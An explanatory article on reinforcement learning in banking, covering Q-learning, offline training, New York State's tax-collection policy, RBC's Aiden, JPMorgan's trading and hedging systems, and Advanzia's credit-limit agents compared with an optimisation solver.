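# Reinforcement learning in banking operations: specifying, testing and constraining agents that lend, trade and allocate resources

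## What reinforcement learning does in a bank

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose a sequence of actions. The agent observes its situation, acts, receives a number called the reward, and then must act again in a new situation. Training changes its choices to increase the total reward over time. The method became widely known through programs that play Go and video games, but much of what banks do also involves repeated choices with delayed results.

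In debt collection, an agent can choose the next contact with a customer who has fallen behind, from a text message to a call by a member of staff. A credit card agent decides whose limit to raise and when. A loan-pricing agent sets the interest rate for each applicant. A higher rate earns more on each loan but drives some applicants away, often the safer ones. An execution agent splits a large order into small ones over the day so that the bank's own trading moves the price as little as possible. A hedging agent adjusts the shares or futures that a bank holds against the options it has sold, weighing the remaining risk against the cost of each trade. A treasury agent decides how much money to place in the payment system each morning and how fast to release payments.

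Published research covers financial markets much more than consumer credit. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (2025), a review that draws on 167 applications from 2020 to 2025, reports the largest gains in market making, where a dealer continuously quotes prices at which it will buy and sell. Such a review depends on published results, and failures are rarely published. For consumer credit, Khraishi and Okhrati (2022) call the literature sparse in *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit*.

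### The decision loop

A bank might use an agent to review a credit card customer's limit every three months. At each review, the agent observes the state, which consists of how much of her limit she uses, how much of each bill she pays off, how many payments she has missed, her current limit and her interest rate. *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning* (Alfonso-Sánchez, Solano and colleagues, 2023) used much the same list for cardholders of Rappi, a Latin American delivery and payments app. The action is to raise the limit by a fixed percentage or leave it unchanged. The reward might be the interest the bank earns from her over the quarter, less any increase in provisions, the money a lender sets aside for expected loan losses. Three months later, the agent observes the next state, which reflects her new balance and payment record, and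 chooses again.

The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. It can be a small table or a neural network with many inputs, and it can involve chance, for instance by raising the limit in 80% of cases that look alike. Training changes the policy, and once the agent is in use, the policy determines what customers get.

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give how likely each next state is for a given state and action. The model assumes that the present state holds everything relevant about the past. Bank customers fit that assumption only loosely. Khraishi and Okhrati give the example of a loan applicant who has just lost her job. She may accept a poor rate because she fears no other offer will come, so she is less sensitive to price and more likely to default,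 and nothing in the application shows it.

An agent's objective is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and quarterly reviews, a pound that arrives a year after the first reward counts for 0.9⁴, or about 66p. The factor applies at each step, so a value that discounts steeply for quarterly decisions can be far too low for more frequent ones. An execution agent that acts once a minute with γ = 0.9 would give almost no weight to rewards an hour away.

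Value is the return an agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy from then on. It can differ sharply from the immediate reward. Raising a credit limit, for example, often costs the lender money at first, because it must set aside provisions for part of the unused credit as well as the balance, while any interest comes later. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate action values would need no further planning, because it could simply choose the available action with the highest value.

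### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, one of the oldest and most widely used algorithms in the field, estimates those numbers from experience. After each step it makes one correction:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the next state, and the "max" term is the highest value the agent currently assigns to any action in that state. The learning rate α sets how much each experience changes the estimate.

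Suppose the agent estimates the value of raising this customer's limit at 10. It raises the limit and receives a reward of 4 for the quarter. In the customer's new state, the best available action has an estimated value of 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward and the discounted future value add up to 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22, which is 12 more than the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards 22, to 10 + 0.1 × 12 = 11.2.

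With a discount factor of zero, the same experience would have lowered the estimated value of raising the limit from 10 to 10 + 0.1 × (4 − 10) = 9.4. The rise to 11.2 comes entirely from the 20, which is itself only an estimate from earlier updates. The algorithm connects a late default to the decision that led to it by using one estimate to correct another. The default first lowers the value of the state just before it, then on later passes the value of the state before that, until the loss reaches the original limit increase.

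It also lets errors spread. The highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so taking the maximum introduces some upward bias. Double Q-learning, which Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues favoured, keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to choose the best action and the other to estimate that action's value.

### Default models, bandits and solvers

Most lenders would handle the same customer with a default model and a fixed rule. The model, fitted to past accounts with known outcomes, estimates the probability that she will stop paying. The rule, which people write, turns that probability into an action. Neither measures what difference the action makes. EY's 2024 discussion paper *Enhancing financial risk management with reinforcement learning* shows the problem in collections. A lender sorts overdue accounts by risk, then has staff call the high-risk customers and uses cheaper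 automated calls for the low-risk ones. Staff end up calling some customers who would not have paid whatever the lender did, and never call some low-risk customers who would have paid after a personal call.

EY sells such systems, and its illustration is more useful than the savings it reports from its own proof of concept. But the illustration only partly supports using reinforcement learning, because a bank could fix this fault without it by estimating each customer's response to each kind of call. Reinforcement learning also takes into account how each action affects later ones. An automated call today may be worth making because of what the customer's reply allows the bank to do next week. Default models still have a role, and both the Rappi study and Khraishi and Okhrati's pricing study include an estimated probability of default in the reward.

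A contextual bandit is a simpler learner that learns by trial which action suits which case, but ignores the state that the action leads to. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor to zero in the update above, which gives 9.4. Ignoring the next state matters little when a bank is choosing between two wordings of a reminder text, and it leaves the bandit with far less to estimate. Credit limits are harder because an increase changes how much the customer can owe long after the quarter in which the bank grants it.

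An optimisation solver suits a bank that can already write down how the world responds to its decisions. *Estimating Policy Functions in Payments Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Castro, Desai and colleagues, 2021) studies two banks that each decide how much central bank money to set aside before the day's payments begin. Setting money aside in the morning costs least, delaying customers' payments costs more, and borrowing at the end of the day costs most. If the day has two periods and both banks know their payments, algebra gives the best amount without any training. Each bank should set aside enough to cover its morning payments, plus any afternoon payments that the other bank's morning transfers won't fund. A bank that must pay 5 in the morning and 8 in the afternoon, and expects to receive 4 in the morning, sets aside 5 + (8 − 4) = 9.

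Castro and colleagues then had agents learn the same game from the costs they incurred, without the equations, and the agents reached the algebraic solution. For a twelve-period day with payments drawn from Canadian data, the researchers had no formula, so they used brute-force search as the benchmark. In this harder case, they report only that both agents learned to reduce their costs.

Where a solver works, it is usually the better tool, and its solution is a benchmark for any agent. Reinforcement learning becomes attractive when nobody knows the transition probabilities or when the problem is too large to solve directly. However, an agent trained in a simulator of customers or markets still depends on the equations that somebody wrote or fitted to build the simulator, and errors in those equations carry over into the agent's policy.

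### Learning on customers and learning from records

In online learning, the agent acts on the real environment while it trains. It has to explore by sometimes taking an action it does not currently rate best, because otherwise it would never discover that a neglected action is better. A common method is to pick an action at random in a small share of cases and the highest-valued action in the rest. With a share of 10% and 100,000 cardholders, the agent would set about 10,000 people's credit limits at random at each review.

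Banks seldom let an agent learn by trial and error on real customers. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues ruled it out at Rappi because credit limit changes that looked random would give customers a poor experience and manage their accounts badly. They also had to wait three months to measure the result of any decision, so an agent could learn from each customer at most four times a year. Khraishi and Okhrati point out that a loan-pricing agent that starts from nothing would begin by quoting bad rates, which would hurt borrowers, lose the lender money and damage its reputation. A borrower may be left with such a rate for decades, even after the agent has learned to set better ones.

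Banks can still run experiments within narrow bounds. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues cite a trial in which a large Turkish retail bank randomly chose who would receive a higher credit limit, but only among customers it had already approved for one. The random choice affected when customers received the increase, and nobody received credit that the bank's ordinary checks would have refused.

Offline reinforcement learning trains on stored records instead of live trials. Each record holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state, so the Q-learning update can use it just as it would use new experience. The rule that produced the records, whether a loan officer's judgement or older software, is called the behaviour policy. The update's "max" term causes difficulty because it covers every action, including those the behaviour policy never took. If a bank has never quoted 15% to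 a certain kind of applicant, the agent's value for that quote is a guess. If the guess is too high, the max term will select it and the error will spread to other estimates, with no live results to correct it. Lenders have varied their prices rather little in the past, so their records have many such gaps.

Khraishi and Okhrati address this problem with an algorithm called conservative Q-learning. During training, it lowers the estimated values of actions that the current policy favours, since those are the most likely to be missing from the records, and raises the estimates for actions that the records contain. The resulting estimates tend to be too low. The agent stays closer to what the bank has done before, but has less chance of finding anything much better.

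The Rappi study uses "offline" in a looser sense. Its agent learned by trial and error in a simulator fitted to historical data, so its random choices affected only simulated customers.

However a policy was trained, the bank must separately decide whether it keeps learning after release. The bank can freeze the policy so that it runs exactly the version it tested. A frozen policy will still treat our cardholder differently next quarter if her state has changed, but it will not adjust to a recession that changes how people in the same state behave. A policy that keeps learning may adapt to such a shift, but it also drifts away from the version the bank approved. The obvious compromise is to retrain the policy at intervals and test it again before each release.

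### Two things called agents

In banking, "agent" can mean either a policy trained on the bank's own objective or, more recently, a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that the bank gives a task in words. From here on, "agent" by itself means the trained policy.

Both use reinforcement learning, which adds to the confusion. Developers of language models use it as one stage of training, with a reward based, for example, on which of two answers people prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites such work alongside studies of hotel pricing and monetary policy. The developer sets the reward in this training. It contains no term for the bank's costs, and the bank cannot change it.

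Ajit Desai has studied payment liquidity with both reinforcement learning and a language model, which allows a direct comparison. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) gave a cash manager's job to o3, an OpenAI model since superseded, by describing it. In the first test, the bank had $10 of liquidity, two $1 payments waiting, and the possibility of an urgent $10 payment in the next period. The model chose to hold back both small payments in all ten runs. Nobody had trained it on payments or told it what a delay costs. In Desai's earlier study with Castro, every cost had to go into the reward as a number, and the agents needed extensive training before they became similarly cautious.

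But the prompt gave no costs of delay, so there was no correct answer for the model to reach. When Aldasoro and Desai cut the chance of the urgent payment to 0.1%, the model still held back the small payments in seven runs out of ten. Suppose that sending them would make the urgent payment one period late. The bank then chooses between delaying $2 for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of delaying $10, so waiting is worthwhile only if a dollar of urgent delay costs more than 200 times as much as a dollar of ordinary delay. That might be true in some banks on some days. Aldasoro and Desai read the steady answers as evidence of a clear precautionary motive. In two harder tests, the repeated answers agreed in nine and then eight runs out of ten, and Aldasoro and Desai judge the answer to one of them less than fully optimal.

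A trained policy can be just as mistaken. But someone at the bank had to specify the cost of a late payment before training, and a reviewer can find that number and challenge it.

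## What banks and public bodies have put into use

In December 2009, New York State's tax department began using a policy trained by reinforcement learning to decide how to pursue people and businesses with overdue tax. The task resembles a bank's collection of overdue loans. The department and IBM built the system together and published a detailed account of it. Banks have said less about their own systems. Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) and JPMorgan have both used trained agents to handle clients' share orders, but the evidence on results comes mostly from the banks' own announcements.

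### Tax collection in New York State

New York State's tax department collects more than $1 billion a year in overdue tax. *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) describes how it used to work. Every case in the call centre followed the same path, starting with a phone call. If the debtor didn't settle, the department issued a warrant, which gives the state a legal claim on the debtor's assets, and then a levy, which orders a third party such as a bank to hand over the debtor's money. Crude rules decided who handled each case. Business debts above a set amount went to staff who visit in person, even when a call would have been enough. Other cases stayed in the call centre so long that the business had closed before anyone visited.

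The state cannot legally issue a levy without an earlier warrant, and the warrant may bring in nothing by itself. A system that counted only the money each action brought in directly would issue too few warrants. Reinforcement learning can credit a warrant with the money from the levy it makes possible.

The agent chooses among eleven actions. It can have the department write to, phone or visit the debtor, issue a warrant or a levy, or take money from the debtor's wages. It can also move the case to a district office or to one of three specialist groups, or take no action. The state consists of about 200 facts about the debtor, such as tax paid last year, bankruptcy filings and the number of payments since the last action. The reward is the money collected.

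IBM trained the policy offline, on records of about 200,000 taxpayers at five to ten points in their histories. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes the procedure. A statistical model first groups debtors who respond similarly into segments and estimates how much each action brings in from each segment. An optimisation solver then allocates actions to segments to collect the most money that staff time allows. In the next round, the model re-estimates each action's value, now including what the debtor is likely to pay later under the solver's allocation. The first round counts only immediate payments, and each later round includes payments further into the future.

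This is close to the Q-learning update, with the solver's allocation in place of the "max" term. The max term would be right only if staff had time to take the best next action for every debtor, and they never do. If a levy would bring in $500 on average, but the department can serve levies on only half the debtors who have warrants, the levy adds about $250 to the value of each warrant. Ordinary Q-learning would add the full $500 and therefore recommend too many warrants.

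Abe and colleagues publish some of the limits. The call centre has 225 staff hours a day, and a phone call takes 0.14 hours, or a little over eight minutes. The department also caps phone calls at 2,000 a day, but staff time would run out after about 1,600, even if the call centre did nothing else.

The department instead enforces legal limits through about 300 legal and business rules written by its staff. Software applies these rules to each case and marks every action as allowed or forbidden. One rule forbids a levy on anyone without a warrant in force, and another forbids letters to a debtor who has an active promise to pay within 30 days. The agent can choose only from the allowed actions, so it cannot choose a forbidden levy, however much money the levy might bring in.

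Abe and colleagues also show how the policy allocates limited staff time. One segment contained 1,625 debtors who had paid tax the year before, had recently stopped paying and appeared able to pay. The system sent 201 of them to district offices and recommended no action on the other 1,424. The policy sets the proportion of similar cases that receive each action, so chance can decide which debtors get attention. A bank that rationed staff time this way would need to be comfortable explaining the role of chance to customers.

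People supervise the system more than they approve its individual decisions. A project team of 5 to 15 checks the rules and allocations and oversees the staffing limits. Between 30 and 40 call centre workers see recommended actions on their screens, and hundreds of specialist staff receive cases from the system. But most of the system's output takes effect directly, as Miller and colleagues count more than 30,000 automated actions a week, against about 8,000 pieces of work that need a person.

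### Whether the system raised the extra $83 million

The department collected $83 million more in 2010 than in 2009, a rise of 8.22%. Collections normally grew by 2% to 4% a year, so Miller and colleagues credit the system with $40 million to $50 million of the increase. By their figures, the 2009 total was about $1.01 billion, and subtracting normal growth from the increase leaves $43 million to $63 million, so their estimate is somewhat cautious. They also project a benefit of $120 million to $150 million over three years, assuming that the first year's gain will recur each year. Their paper gives the original target as $90 million on one page and $99 million on another.

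These figures all compare one year with another. The department did not keep a group of debtors under the old rules during 2010, so the $83 million also includes the effect of everything else that changed between the years.

Miller and colleagues argue that the other changes should have reduced collections. In 2009 the state had begun requiring banks to match their account holders against its list of debtors. The matching opened many new accounts to levies and helped push collections up 6%, but the department expected this effect to fade. The call centre was also short of staff until October 2010. The department had forecast growth of only 3%, almost all of it from the new system.

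The staffing shortage is a good argument, since fewer staff would normally collect less. The economic argument is weaker. Miller and colleagues say the department feared a delayed effect from the recession because collections had fallen after the previous one, but they also report that this fall came in the second year of recovery, with no real impact in the first. The economy began to recover in mid-to-late 2009, so 2010 may have been too early for a repeat, and some debtors may have found it easier to pay. The forecast allowed about $30 million for the system, and the actual increase was $53 million higher, so either the system did far better than the department expected or something else helped.

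The results for individual actions are more convincing, because they concern decisions that the system influenced directly. In 2010 the department issued 9% fewer warrants and collected 22% more per warrant. It served 3% fewer levies and collected 11% more per levy. Total revenue also rose, by about 11% from warrants and 8% from levies, so the higher averages did not come only from dropping the least productive cases. Abe, Melville and colleagues (2011) report that 35,000 fewer taxpayers faced these measures. The average age of cases reaching field offices fell by 9.3%, and the offices collected 12% more. That fits the old complaint that visits came too late, although a recovering economy could also have raised the amount collected per case.

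The department had the means to run a better test, because its software could run two models side by side until the difference between them was statistically significant. If it had randomly assigned some debtors to the old rules, both groups would have faced the same economy, bank-matching programme and staff shortages. Miller and colleagues report no such comparison. Abe and colleagues estimated from past records that the policy performed much better than the department's earlier practice. But their estimate depends on how likely the old process was to take each action, which they had to infer from the same records.

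A trained policy appears to have run a large collections operation for a year, within legal and staffing limits, while revenue rose and enforcement fell. It remains uncertain how much of the revenue was due to the policy. All the accounts come from the department, which had invested about $4 million in the project, and IBM, which had spent about $5 million on research and was preparing to sell the engine to others.

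Miller and colleagues cite earlier work at General Electric, published in 1992, that used a Markov decision process to manage overdue consumer credit. General Electric fixed the states in advance and estimated the transition probabilities before solving for a policy, whereas the New York system finds its segments during training. The New York results may not carry over to banks, because the state can take money from a debtor's bank account once it has a warrant, and taxpayers, unlike bank customers, cannot go elsewhere if they dislike how they are treated.

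### RBC's Aiden

RBC launched Aiden in October 2020 for clients trading American and Canadian shares. The client decides what to buy or sell, how much and by when, and Aiden decides how urgently to trade at each moment. RBC Borealis' *Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution*, an explanation from the bank's AI research arm, describes choices ranging from doing nothing or withdrawing existing orders to accepting the best price on offer and trading at once. A separate system, not the agent, turns each choice into an order with a price and a quantity.

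Aiden's first version was designed to match or beat VWAP, the volume-weighted average price of all trades in the period. If 100 shares trade at $10.00 and 300 at $10.20, the VWAP is $10.15. If Aiden buys at an average of $10.17, its shortfall, known as slippage, is 2 cents, or about 20 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The reward depends on this gap, but the final VWAP is not known until the period ends. RBC trains the agent in a simulated market built from historical trading data, sometimes with several agents competing.

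The second version, Aiden Arrival, followed in November 2022. It measures slippage against the market price when the order reaches the broker. If that price was $10.00, the same purchase at $10.17 has slippage of 17 cents instead of 2. Some of the rise may come from the bank's own buying, which also raises VWAP, so the first version's measure understates the cost of that buying. The rest comes from market movements that Aiden did not cause, which make slippage against the arrival price a noisier measure of skill.

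RBC Capital Markets (2022) mentions guardrails in its announcement of Aiden Arrival. James Hilton, who runs the bank's electronic trading services in Europe, writes that Aiden has discretion within guardrails and defined parameters (Hilton, in *RBC’s Aiden VWAP*). Neither explains what the limits cover or what happens when Aiden reaches one. The clearest restrictions are part of Aiden's design. The client sets the order and the deadline, and Aiden can only choose from a list.

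It is also unclear whether Aiden's policy changes after release. RBC's announcements describe software that learns from each action and gains experience in real time. But RBC Borealis describes training in simulation, and its list of inputs includes Aiden's own recent actions and the number of shares left to trade. A policy that stopped learning after training would still respond to those inputs during an order. Anyone approving the system would need to know whether it keeps learning after release or only responds to new inputs.

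RBC has published little about Aiden's performance. In its launch announcement, reproduced in Markets Media's *RBC Capital Markets Launches AI-powered Trading Platform* (2020), the bank claims that Aiden can "significantly reduce slippage" against VWAP in American shares. It bases this claim on a standardised evaluation framework designed to remove bias, but doesn't give a figure, the number of orders or what Aiden was compared with. RBC also claims that Aiden adapted to the market swings of the Covid-19 pandemic and preserved performance. RBC Capital Markets (2021) repeated that claim when Aiden won an industry award, again without a measurement. The numbers that do appear in these announcements, such as 32 million calculations per order and more than 300 inputs for Aiden Arrival, describe the software's size.

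RBC has since introduced the VWAP version in the UK and Europe, along with Aiden Insights, a tool that staff use to explain the algorithm's behaviour to clients. Risk.net's article *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* reports a plan to use the same technology for currencies and interest-rate products. The expansion suggests that RBC considers Aiden worth the cost, but it doesn't show how much better a client's orders would fare.

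### JPMorgan's share and currency algorithms

JPMorgan began testing LOXM, a share-trading system, in Europe in early 2017. Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017), relaying a Financial Times report, describes a system that learned from billions of historical and simulated trades, with limits on its trading behaviour. According to *Exploring data with AI* (2018), an article from the futures industry trade association FIA, JPMorgan reportedly began using LOXM worldwide at the end of 2017.

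LOXM's role is narrower than its publicity suggested. Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM and why we shouldn’t be using single stock algos* (2018) covers a conference where Vaslav Glukhov, who led quantitative research for the bank's electronic trading in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, described the agent. It places limit orders, which set the worst price the client will accept, and chooses each order's size, price and time in the market. If an order waits too long, the bank may have to trade at a worse price later. The bank's staff set the business objectives, the range of order sizes and shares, and the reward.

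The software that makes these order-level decisions is part of a larger trading system. *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (Bacoyannis, 2018), from the same JPMorgan business, explains that execution algorithms work at several levels and must satisfy clients whose aims can conflict. A better placement agent cannot make up for a bad decision elsewhere in that system, such as how much of a large order to trade in the morning.

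Pulse reported JPMorgan's claim that LOXM had brought significant savings in trials and far outperformed existing manual and automated methods. A useful comparison would require similar orders, since a new algorithm that receives easier ones will look better even if it trades no better. FIA asked JPMorgan for an interview and got no response. In May 2018, months after the reported worldwide launch, Glukhov told the conference that the prospects for deep learning in electronic trading were not yet clear and that the bank was moving step by step. He also said that the bank had to be able to explain the agent's behaviour to clients and regulators, and could not simply point to its training.

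That requirement proved important in currency trading. In 2019 JPMorgan launched DNA, a deep neural network that chose how to place orders and which execution style to use, with the aim of moving the market less. The bank later phased it out. Risk.net's *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* reports that JPMorgan cited complexity and problems with interpreting data, and turned to simpler models that it could explain more easily to clients. JPMorgan had linked DNA to reinforcement learning at launch, but may not have trained it that way. The withdrawal is relevant either way, because trading policies trained by reinforcement learning usually rely on the same kind of network, and a bank may drop a model it cannot explain even after building it.

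### Hedging options at JPMorgan

The usual way to hedge options is to calculate how sensitive their value is to each market variable, then trade to cancel those sensitivities. JPMorgan tried to automate this for one portfolio in 2008 but soon gave up, according to WatersTechnology's *Machine Learning Takes Aim at Black-Scholes*. The standard sensitivities ignore trading costs, so people had to keep correcting the results by hand.

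In deep hedging, a bank trains a neural network to choose hedging trades directly, and includes trading costs in the training.

JPMorgan first applied machine learning to part of its business in standard options on share indices. Risk.net's *JP Morgan turns to machine learning for options hedging* reports the bank's claim that it could hedge faster and so quote prices for larger volumes. Those results are useful to the business, but they don't show that the hedges were better, because a fast hedge can still leave the bank with more risk or higher costs. The article also mentions the models' potential to cut the cost of hedging some derivatives by up to 80%.

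In October 2021 JPMorgan began testing deep hedging on cliquets, options whose terms reset on scheduled dates. These are harder to hedge than standard options because their final value depends on the path the market takes. Risk.net's *JP Morgan testing deep hedging of exotics* describes tests in the bank's internal books, using a network trained on simulated data. The bank expected to go live within months. This is weaker evidence than a confirmed launch, and the bank's earlier use of machine learning on index options does not confirm one, because the products and possibly the methods differ. The bank's researchers have also worked on a version that can hedge any book of options, whereas the earlier engine had to learn one book at a time (*JP Morgan quants are building deep hedging 2.0*).

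### Simulated results and other kinds of AI

Simulations provide much more precise figures, which are easily mistaken for trading results. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) reports average slippage against the arrival price of 2.13 basis points for its best agent and 5.23 for a standard VWAP strategy. The test simulated trades for 4,900 orders worth $21 billion, so the difference comes to about $6.5 million in simulated savings.

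The simulator's model of how trading moves prices explains more than 2% of the variation in data not used to fit it. A low figure is normal, because share prices move for many reasons besides one firm's orders, but the real cost of trading could still differ considerably from the simulated cost. The researchers take their results as evidence that the simulator is realistic, but an agent can beat a benchmark just as easily in an unrealistic market.

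An article from CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, reports a larger gain. In about two-thirds of simulations, its agent beat a strategy that spreads trades evenly over time, by an average of 20 basis points, or about $10,000 on a $5 million order. This study and the previous one used different benchmarks and simulators, so their gains are not comparable, and neither is a forecast of what a bank would save.

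A bank affiliation on a paper does not show that the bank uses the system either. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (Hafsi and Vittori, 2024) describes an execution agent trained in ABIDES, a market simulator. Vittori works at Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, but the study is research and does not describe a system that the bank runs. The Rappi work on credit limits is also research, since its agent learned from simulated customers.

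Other announcements describe real deployments of technology other than reinforcement learning. In August 2026, RBC (2026) publicised an award for its AI-assisted credit underwriting and reported better approval rates and faster decisions. The bank built that system on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. A lender can use such a model to assess applicants without training any policy on a reward, so the award is not evidence that reinforcement learning works in lending. FIA reports that ING cut trading costs by 25% in a six-month trial of Katana, which learns from past trades to recommend bond prices to human traders, who decide how to use them.

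### The deployments compared

The table covers live systems, tests and plans, and leaves out the simulation studies.

| Task | Stage reached | Evidence | Independence of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax collection, New York State | In use from December 2009 | $83 million (8%) more collected in 2010 than in 2009, with fewer warrants and levies; no control group | Low: the department and IBM wrote the accounts |
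| Share orders against VWAP, RBC's Aiden | Launched in North America in 2020, later in the UK and Europe | Claim of significantly lower slippage, without a figure | Low: RBC's own claim |
| Share orders against the arrival price, RBC's Aiden | Launched in North America in 2022 | Stated aim of reducing slippage, without a result | Low: RBC's own description |
| Currencies and interest-rate products, RBC's Aiden | Planned | No results at the planning stage | Low: RBC's plan, reported by Risk.net |
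| Placing limit orders for shares, JPMorgan's LOXM | European trial in 2017, then a reported worldwide launch | Claim of significant savings in trials | Low: JPMorgan's claim, relayed by the press |
| Currency orders, JPMorgan's DNA (link to reinforcement learning uncertain) | Launched in 2019, later withdrawn | JPMorgan cited complexity and problems interpreting data | Moderate: the bank's own account, but against its commercial interest |
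| Hedging standard index options, JPMorgan (machine learning; possibly a forerunner of deep hedging) | Live on part of the business | Claim of faster hedging and larger quoted volumes | Low: JPMorgan's claim, reported by Risk.net |
| Hedging cliquets, JPMorgan's deep hedging | Internal tests from October 2021, launch expected | Test under way, with no outcome reported | Low: JPMorgan's statement, reported by Risk.net |

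## Deciding whether the problem needs reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning costs more to build and check than a model that predicts default combined with a fixed rule, so a bank should first find out whether a simpler method would work. Advanzia Bank, a credit card lender in Luxembourg, has published an unusually clear comparison of the two approaches, in which the reinforcement learning agents performed worse.

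### The suitability tests

A bank should first ask whether an action taken now changes its later options. If it doesn't, a contextual bandit is enough. A bandit can choose between two welcome offers for new applicants, but it is a poor fit for setting credit limits.

Some problems are harder to classify. *Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs* (2019) gives the example of an engineer who cannot tell whether product recommendations change what customers want later. A bank can look for such effects in its records by finding customers who were in similar states but received different actions, and comparing their states several months later. If those later states are much the same, a bandit is probably enough. The comparison can mislead if staff chose the actions for reasons the records don't include.

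The next consideration is how long a decision takes to produce a result. Most of the working systems in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* make frequent decisions and get quick feedback. DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, matches drivers to passengers every two seconds, whereas the Rappi researchers had to wait three months to measure the effect of a credit limit. Reinforcement learning is designed partly to handle delayed rewards, so a slow result doesn't rule it out. But if a result takes a year, five years of records cover only five successive rounds of decisions, and the economy may have changed between them.

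The records must also contain varied actions, ideally with the probability that each was chosen. Even then, they may miss the situations that a new policy would create. The survey simulates a shop whose customers come to expect discounts if it offers them often. One set of records came from choosing among six discounts at random, so every discount appeared many times. The best policy rarely offered a discount, so in 75% of its decisions, customers expected smaller discounts than in 99% of the random records. Records from seven past policies covered those situations much better. A bank that has changed its lending rules several times may therefore have more useful records than one that experimented under a single rule.

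If the records are too limited, the bank needs a simulator or a safe way to learn from real customers. China Lodging Group, a budget hotel chain, could not build a demand simulator it trusted, so its agent learned from real bookings at five Shanghai hotels. When the agent explored, it could move the average discount only one step from the level it currently estimated to be best. An optimiser then decided how many rooms to release at each rate. The survey reports that revenue per available room rose 11.8% against a weighted mix of comparable hotels.

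A hotel can learn that way because a badly priced room loses only part of one night's revenue, and the hotel can change the price the next day. A bank that sets a credit limit too high may not be able to correct it before the customer borrows the money. The more expensive and harder to reverse a mistake is, the more the bank must rely on records and simulation, and the more their quality matters.

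Finally, the bank should check whether a rule, a bandit or a solver does as well. The survey reports that well-tuned inventory-ordering rules often beat standard deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. In its own simulations, exact calculation, where possible, generally matched or beat reinforcement learning. Live reinforcement learning systems typically improved on an established method by only 1% or 2%. Before paying for an agent, the bank can estimate how much it could improve on its current method.

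A lender may not need even a bandit. *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (Kiatsupaibul, Chansiripas and colleagues, 2022) simulates a lender that receives 100 applications in each round and approves ten. Ordinary credit scoring approves the ten applicants with the lowest estimated risk, then updates the model with their results. Two exploring bandits sometimes approve riskier applicants to learn about them. When all applicants follow one pattern of default, ordinary scoring does best, because the new applicants in each round provide enough variety. When there are four groups that default for different reasons, ordinary scoring settles on one group too early, and the exploring bandits do better. When the pattern of default is too complex for the model that all three methods share, ordinary scoring again does best, but none of the methods makes a profit. In that case,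 the lender should improve its default model before considering exploration.

### Advanzia's agents against a solver

*AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit* (Bousoulas and Grassitelli, 2025) compared two agents with an optimisation solver on 1,000 simulated card customers over 24 months. Both authors work at Advanzia, and they designed the simulated customers to resemble German cardholders with weak credit histories.

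Each customer starts with a limit between €100 and €500. At each step, an agent chooses one of ten actions, from no change to a 40% increase, up to a maximum of €10,000. It cannot lower a limit. The simulator calculates the profit from each customer as:

profit = limit × share used × [(1 − PD) × interest rate − PD × (1 − recovery rate)]

PD is the probability of default, and the recovery rate is the share of a defaulted balance that the bank gets back. While the part in square brackets is negative, the bank loses money on every euro the customer borrows and should keep her limit low. Once it turns positive, the bank wants a higher limit but can raise it by at most 40% at a time, so going from €300 to €10,000 takes at least 11 increases. An early decision therefore affects profit many months later, so the task passes the first test.

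In the simulator, a higher limit increases how much credit a customer uses and reduces the share that the bank recovers, but her probability of default changes over time independently of the limit. This is an important omission because extra borrowing could make real customers more likely to default.

The first agent, Double DQN, applies Double Q-learning with neural networks instead of a table of values. The second is an actor-critic agent, which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate the value of each state. Bousoulas and Grassitelli trained each agent for 500 episodes, or runs through the simulation. The solver used the same customer dynamics, written as a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It had slightly more freedom than the agents because it could choose any increase up to 40%.

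| | Solver | Double DQN | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit over 24 months | €458,000 | €349,000 (76% of solver) | €312,000 (68%) |
| Monthly profit after limits settle | €31,000 | €24,000 (77%) | €27,000 (87%) |

Bousoulas and Grassitelli's claim that a well-tuned actor-critic agent captures more than 85% of the optimum is true only of monthly profit after about a year, when limits have levelled off. Their conclusion pairs the same percentage with a claim that the best agent earned over €380,000, but neither agent in their table earned that much, and that amount would be only 83% of the solver's total. Their conference slides, *AI Powered Credit Limit Decisions* (2025), repeat both claims, although the paper's final discussion gives the range as 68% to 76%.

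The actor-critic total is uncertain. The paper calculates it from 11 months with an average loss of €2,700 and 13 months with a profit of €27,000, which comes to about €321,000.

Double DQN started making money around month 8, while actor-critic took until about month 10 and lost roughly €25,000 more in the early months. At the profit rates the two settled into, actor-critic would need about another year after the study to make up the €37,000 difference in total profit. Bousoulas and Grassitelli attribute its early losses to exploration, during which it occasionally gave large limits to high-risk customers.

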